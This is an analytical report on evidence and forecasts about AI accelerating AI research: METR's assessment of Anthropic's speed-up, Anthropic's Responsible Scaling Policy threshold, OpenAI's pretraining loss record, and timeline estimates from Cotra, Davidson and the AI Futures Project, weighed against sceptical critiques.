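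The public data allow other interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models had raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted the scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits them well.

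The LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* contains a more serious challenge. Its pseudonymous author observed that OpenAI's scores on the public index had also begun to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI agents with that acceleration, since they were still too weak. Anthropic's later acceleration might therefore have come from the same new training method, which it adopted on a large scale about a year after OpenAI. Epoch AI similarly found an acceleration on three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models.

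METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025 is compatible with this explanation. The disagreement is about why progress stayed fast through 2026, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. More data would help settle it, because a new training method should raise the rate of progress once, whereas growing help from AI should keep raising it.

### The "dramatic acceleration" threshold

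The estimate matters to Anthropic's safety rules because the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

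During 2026, Anthropic moved towards saying it had reached this point. In April it said its acceleration was "well short" of a sustained doubling caused by AI. In its public risk report in August, it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

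METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic already had. The index alone cannot show whether progress is just below or just above twice the old rate, because its confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

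### Evidence from outside Anthropic

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

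This does not mean that AI progress sped up sevenfold, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. Models improved enormously in that time, mostly through later training. Loss had been falling so slowly that even an ordinary improvement in pretraining would look dramatic by comparison.

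AI help may not be the cause either. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. Such a backlog would explain the sudden bend in the record. But AI could have helped clear the backlog, and the loss data cannot show how much it helped.

Other measures of OpenAI's models do not show the same break. In early December, METR suggested that this might be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes the idea as a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed research note. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve the same week, so outsiders can now look at pretraining at two companies.

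If AI speeds up research in general, discoveries should become more frequent. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for such an increase in public records up to August. Reports of security flaws had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 39 reported flaws by early August, compared with six in all of 2025, and AI had found at least 18 of the 39. Mathematics had probably sped up too, though Cunningham and Rush found this harder to measure.

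Cunningham and Rush saw no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic efficiency, the category closest to AI research. One of them, the nanoGPT speedrun, is a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. AI had contributed five improvements to it, which accounted for a fairly small share of the total progress. They called the lack of acceleration a puzzle and warned that AI companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret. Secrecy could explain why the nanoGPT record looks ordinary when Anthropic's internal measures don't, but it cannot explain why AI had helped so little with a problem that was open to everyone.

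### Why the figures differ

Much of the disagreement comes from when the measurements were made. METR collected the data for its second trial mostly in late 2025. According to Kwa, Anthropic's staff were then merging about 2.5 times as much code per person as they had before AI agents. The figure rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Even if much of that code has little value, AI was doing far more of the work by the time METR's evaluators arrived at Anthropic.

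The tasks also differ in how much room they leave for improvement. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The nanoGPT competition involves similar work, but people had already spent years removing inefficiencies from the code. The contrast suggests that AI is very good at finding known kinds of improvement in neglected code and less good at advancing a record that experts have already worked hard to improve. A laboratory does both kinds of work, so neither result represents its whole research programme.

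The staff's estimate of a 12-fold labour uplift looks too large to match METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup in progress, even though both are for the same company in the same autumn. By Greenblatt's conversion, a 12-fold labour uplift would speed up progress 2.9-fold. Staff may be overestimating the uplift, as the developers in METR's first trial did. But METR's figure is also an average over a year in which AI became much more useful, and the latest tools have had little time to affect finished models. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimated that by autumn, doubling the rate of progress would require a labour uplift of about ten.

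In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling its rate of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, or 40-fold if it meant the staff's fourfold figure. By November, METR estimated that progress was about twice the old rate, while the uplift that staff reported had only tripled. If both figures are roughly right, Anthropic had underestimated how much a given gain in researchers' productivity would speed up its progress.

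## Forecasts that build on the speed-up

Cotra gave a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a milestone that AI would reach sooner than people guessed. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, a little over two years after her essay, with 35 points out of 42. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions about AI. Of the five that have been settled, only the one about the medal came true. The other four overestimated how fast AI would progress, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

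Even if the medal came earlier than most people in 2023 expected, its date does not confirm Cotra's mechanism. METR dates the start of the acceleration at Anthropic to October 2025, three months after the Olympiad, and the winning system came from a different company. AI companies had also raised their spending and begun to train reasoning models, and either change could have brought the medal forward without AI doing any research. A fair test would require a forecast from 2023 with an explicit assumption about how much AI would help.

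### What forecasters expected in 2025

Forecasts of the acceleration itself test the argument more directly. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025) describes a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The study surveyed eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events in general.

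The main question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018, which would require three times the earlier average pace. Growth from any cause would count, including higher spending, but both groups thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to speed up much. They expected the fastest gains to come from improvements made after a model's main training run.

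| Outcome | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | over 18% | under 0.5% |

If AI succeeded at month-long projects, the two groups' forecasts would move close together. The experts' median hardly moved, perhaps because they already expected this or because a median of eight answers is noisy. Neither group thought that beating humans on day-long research tasks would mean much, since many of them expected AI to do that by 2027.

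The extreme events included a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use in a single year. For these events, even a tenfold acceleration of AI would not have closed the gap. The experts mostly thought a threefold acceleration implied AI with general human-level ability. The superforecasters pointed to physical barriers and to people intervening.

A sample of 18 is too small to establish what experts in general believed, and on several questions the participants differed by several orders of magnitude. Later events give some reason to discount the superforecasters' 8%. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Those forecasts were about what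 AI can do, so they provide little evidence about the superforecasters' judgement on energy use or disasters.

### Cotra's milestones in 2026

In January 2026 Cotra defined AI research as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its technical progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. This doesn't require AI to do all the work, because people could still be responsible for almost a quarter of the pace. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, called the 25% "pretty arbitrary" and warned that when someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple their median forecast.

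She also forecast that by the end of 2026 the best AI agents would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Twenty-four hours is three working days, the length of project she had doubted models could complete in 2023. The best model in January managed about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to slightly under 20 hours by December.

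Cotra revised the forecast in less than two months. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in March she conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her figure was much too low. She now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was imprecise, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she found the underlying results hard to dismiss. Of 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra has a good record as a forecaster. She came third of more than 400 entrants in a survey of forecasts for 2025, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. Her error shows that progress was faster than the trend, but it doesn't show that AI's own help was the reason.

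The same post contains an argument that matters more for the feedback loop. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before, but a team usually finishes a project of several months faster than one person would. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, then agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work could take on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

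In April she replaced the single 25% threshold with three milestones, which can apply to any industry:

- **Adequacy:** AI could make some progress with no humans at all, however slowly. Farm machinery falls short of this, because without people the harvest would drop to nothing.
- **Parity:** removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the humans.
- **Supremacy:** removing the humans would speed progress up, as it already does for anyone trying to win chess games cheaply.

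Cotra expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and would not have been totally shocked if it had already happened. Parity might take another couple of years. Her January definition requires somewhat more than parity. She also pointed out that adequacy would be hard to notice, since no company would hand its research to AI the moment AI became barely able to do it.

Parity is easier to connect with measurements. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, removing the AI would cut the pace by about 41%. A company in that position would reach parity once firing all its researchers would slow its progress by less than 41%. METR's assessment supports a rough estimate of the slowdown from removing AI, but no company has tested the slowdown from firing all its researchers.

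### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

Cotra returned to her 2023 argument on 6 November 2026, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. She used the assessment's finding that progress had roughly doubled to calculate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working.

If the growth of training runs has not sped up, better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. To double the overall rate of progress, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast as before if they used to supply two thirds of it, or three times as fast if they used to supply half. Cotra also arrived at 2.5 to 3, then widened the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

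Cotra then assumed that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, so that a fourfold labour uplift only doubles the speed at which algorithms improve. The required uplift is then the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Much of the result depends on this assumption, which is equivalent to an exponent of 0.5 in Greenblatt's conversion, close to his central guess. A 2.5-fold speed-up in algorithms would require an uplift of less than 4 times with his alternative exponent of 0.7, and about 21 times with 0.3.

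She then raised the figure to about 10, because AI has to help more and more to sustain the new pace as the easy ideas run out. She gave no formula for this step and wrote that the figure could plausibly be substantially higher or lower. It is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report, but the range is so wide that reports of 5 or 20 would also have been compatible with the calculation.

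Cotra compared a tenfold uplift to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passed in the outside world. She doubted that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring more people, no matter how many.

Cotra then extrapolated the trend in a passage that Häggström (2026) quotes at length in *Crunch time is now more than ever*. About a year of AI progress had taken Anthropic from a modest acceleration to a doubled pace. If the next doubling needs the same amount of progress, it will take six months at the new pace, the one after that three months, and the next six weeks. Continued indefinitely, these intervals add up to one year, by which time progress would in theory be infinite. In reality, software efficiency would eventually reach a limit, though Cotra expects that limit to be very far off. She concluded that METR's finding "naively implies" extreme superintelligence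 within a year.

The conclusion depends heavily on how much progress each doubling takes. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, put the gain in ability over the same period at about two years' worth of earlier progress, an estimate that would double every interval. If ideas get harder to find, later doublings may also need more progress than earlier ones. The table shows these possibilities, starting from twice the old pace.

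| Progress behind the last doubling, at the old pace | Progress each new doubling needs, compared with the one before | Length of the next three doublings, in months | All later doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | the same | 6, 3, 1.5 | 1 year |
| 2 years | the same | 12, 6, 3 | 2 years |
| 1 year | 1.5 times as much | 9, 6.8, 5.1 | 3 years |
| 1 year | twice as much | 12, 12, 12 | no end |

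In the last case, the pace still doubles every year, so AI would be improving 16 times as fast as before within three years. That would be extraordinary, but it isn't enough on its own to predict superintelligence by the end of 2027.

Davidson also doubted that the trend would continue smoothly. He updated strongly towards shorter AI timelines because AI was adding far more useful labour than he had expected for its level of ability. METR's finding also counts against the view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in computing power. Davidson finds it more plausible that a compute bottleneck would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, but a doubling cannot test this more moderate view. Under such a cap, the first one or two doublings in Cotra's series could happen on schedule and the rest might never happen. METR reported no sign of significant bottlenecks over the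 following 12 months, but was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several of them.

Häggström quotes Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, who puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, citing METR's finding as the main recent evidence and Cotra's post as a simplified version of the modelling.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

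The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group has revised its dates repeatedly and has also changed the kind of evidence it relies on.

At first, progress seemed slower than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's final stretch would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

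In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave earlier dates than before for an "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both relied on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and they now thought this length was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

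That last change exposed a weakness in the method. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what task length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding, the latter being their favourite method, but the dates barely moved.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that METR's assessment changed their views a great deal, because its figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The estimate put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the group's other measures had been running behind the scenario.

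They then estimated when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is closer to Cotra's parity than to full automation, since humans might still contribute.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's judgement about which research to pursue keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
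| Labour uplift reported by staff keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's research tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation | late 2027 |
| Each point on the capabilities index keeps adding more to research speed than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software progress sustains itself | some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

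All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

The forecast dates are close together, but the methods are not independent. Most use figures from Anthropic, and some use staff estimates of their own uplift. Several of the simple extrapolations leave out any further acceleration, which would make their dates too late. If staff overestimate their uplift, the dates based on those estimates would be too early.

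The full model's date has a different problem, which is that it rests on unusual runs, because a 1.7-fold speed-up was so unlikely under the model. If the model failed because its structure is wrong, those runs may be a poor guide to 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required the runs to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in those runs than in the typical run that matched only the November figure.

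Some people who accept METR's finding doubt the dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the baseline. But if nobody slows down, he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He also thought that much of the updating was overdue. Mowshowitz had noted that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report, so anyone who believed that estimate had less to learn from METR.

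Some former sceptics now largely accept short timelines. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027, partly because AI has improved rapidly in fields where answers are easy to check.

### Benchmarks, real work and institutions

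The main dispute is whether those gains carry over to research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated benchmark results with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He looked at the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. For the same models, the benchmark-based figure was 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal use and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September 2026, the extrapolation gave almost 27 hours, while OpenAI's data gave about 12 minutes. The gap had widened since June.

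Naam lists three replies from critics: the capabilities index may be a poor basis for estimating task lengths, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some tasks in the internal data may be impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a lot at an 80% threshold. If 15% of requests were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to pass. Naam's comparison also provides no direct evidence about Anthropic, which he criticises for not releasing similar data. It weakens the April forecasts, which depended on task length, more than the November ones, which start from an observed change in the pace of progress.

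In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They expect abilities to keep improving quickly and take the feedback loop seriously, but they object that most tests of it use checkable tasks. In their own first test, frontier agents tried to carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This result is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's full model. In the typical run that matches METR's estimate, AI chooses research directions as well as a median human researcher by September 2026.

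The rejected papers are not decisive either, because agents that cannot produce a good paper alone may still greatly speed up a laboratory when people choose the questions, as in the stage Cotra described in 2023. The test tells us more about how soon AI could replace researchers than about whether it is helping them now. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it regularly with better models, which could show whether agents are getting closer to producing good papers alone.

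They also expect that once AI becomes capable, people and organisations will set the pace of change in society more than AI's abilities will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers find faster ways to test drugs. A forecast that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 could therefore come true long before the obsolescence regime begins.

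Cotra had replied to this in her 2025 conversation with Narayanan. She said companies might use their AI mainly for AI research and hardware, earning just enough elsewhere to keep going, and leave products such as personal assistants until much better AI made them easy to build. The outside world would then see slow adoption until shortly before very large changes. She asked Narayanan what he would think if AI companies were found to be letting AI systems lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move significant sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views.
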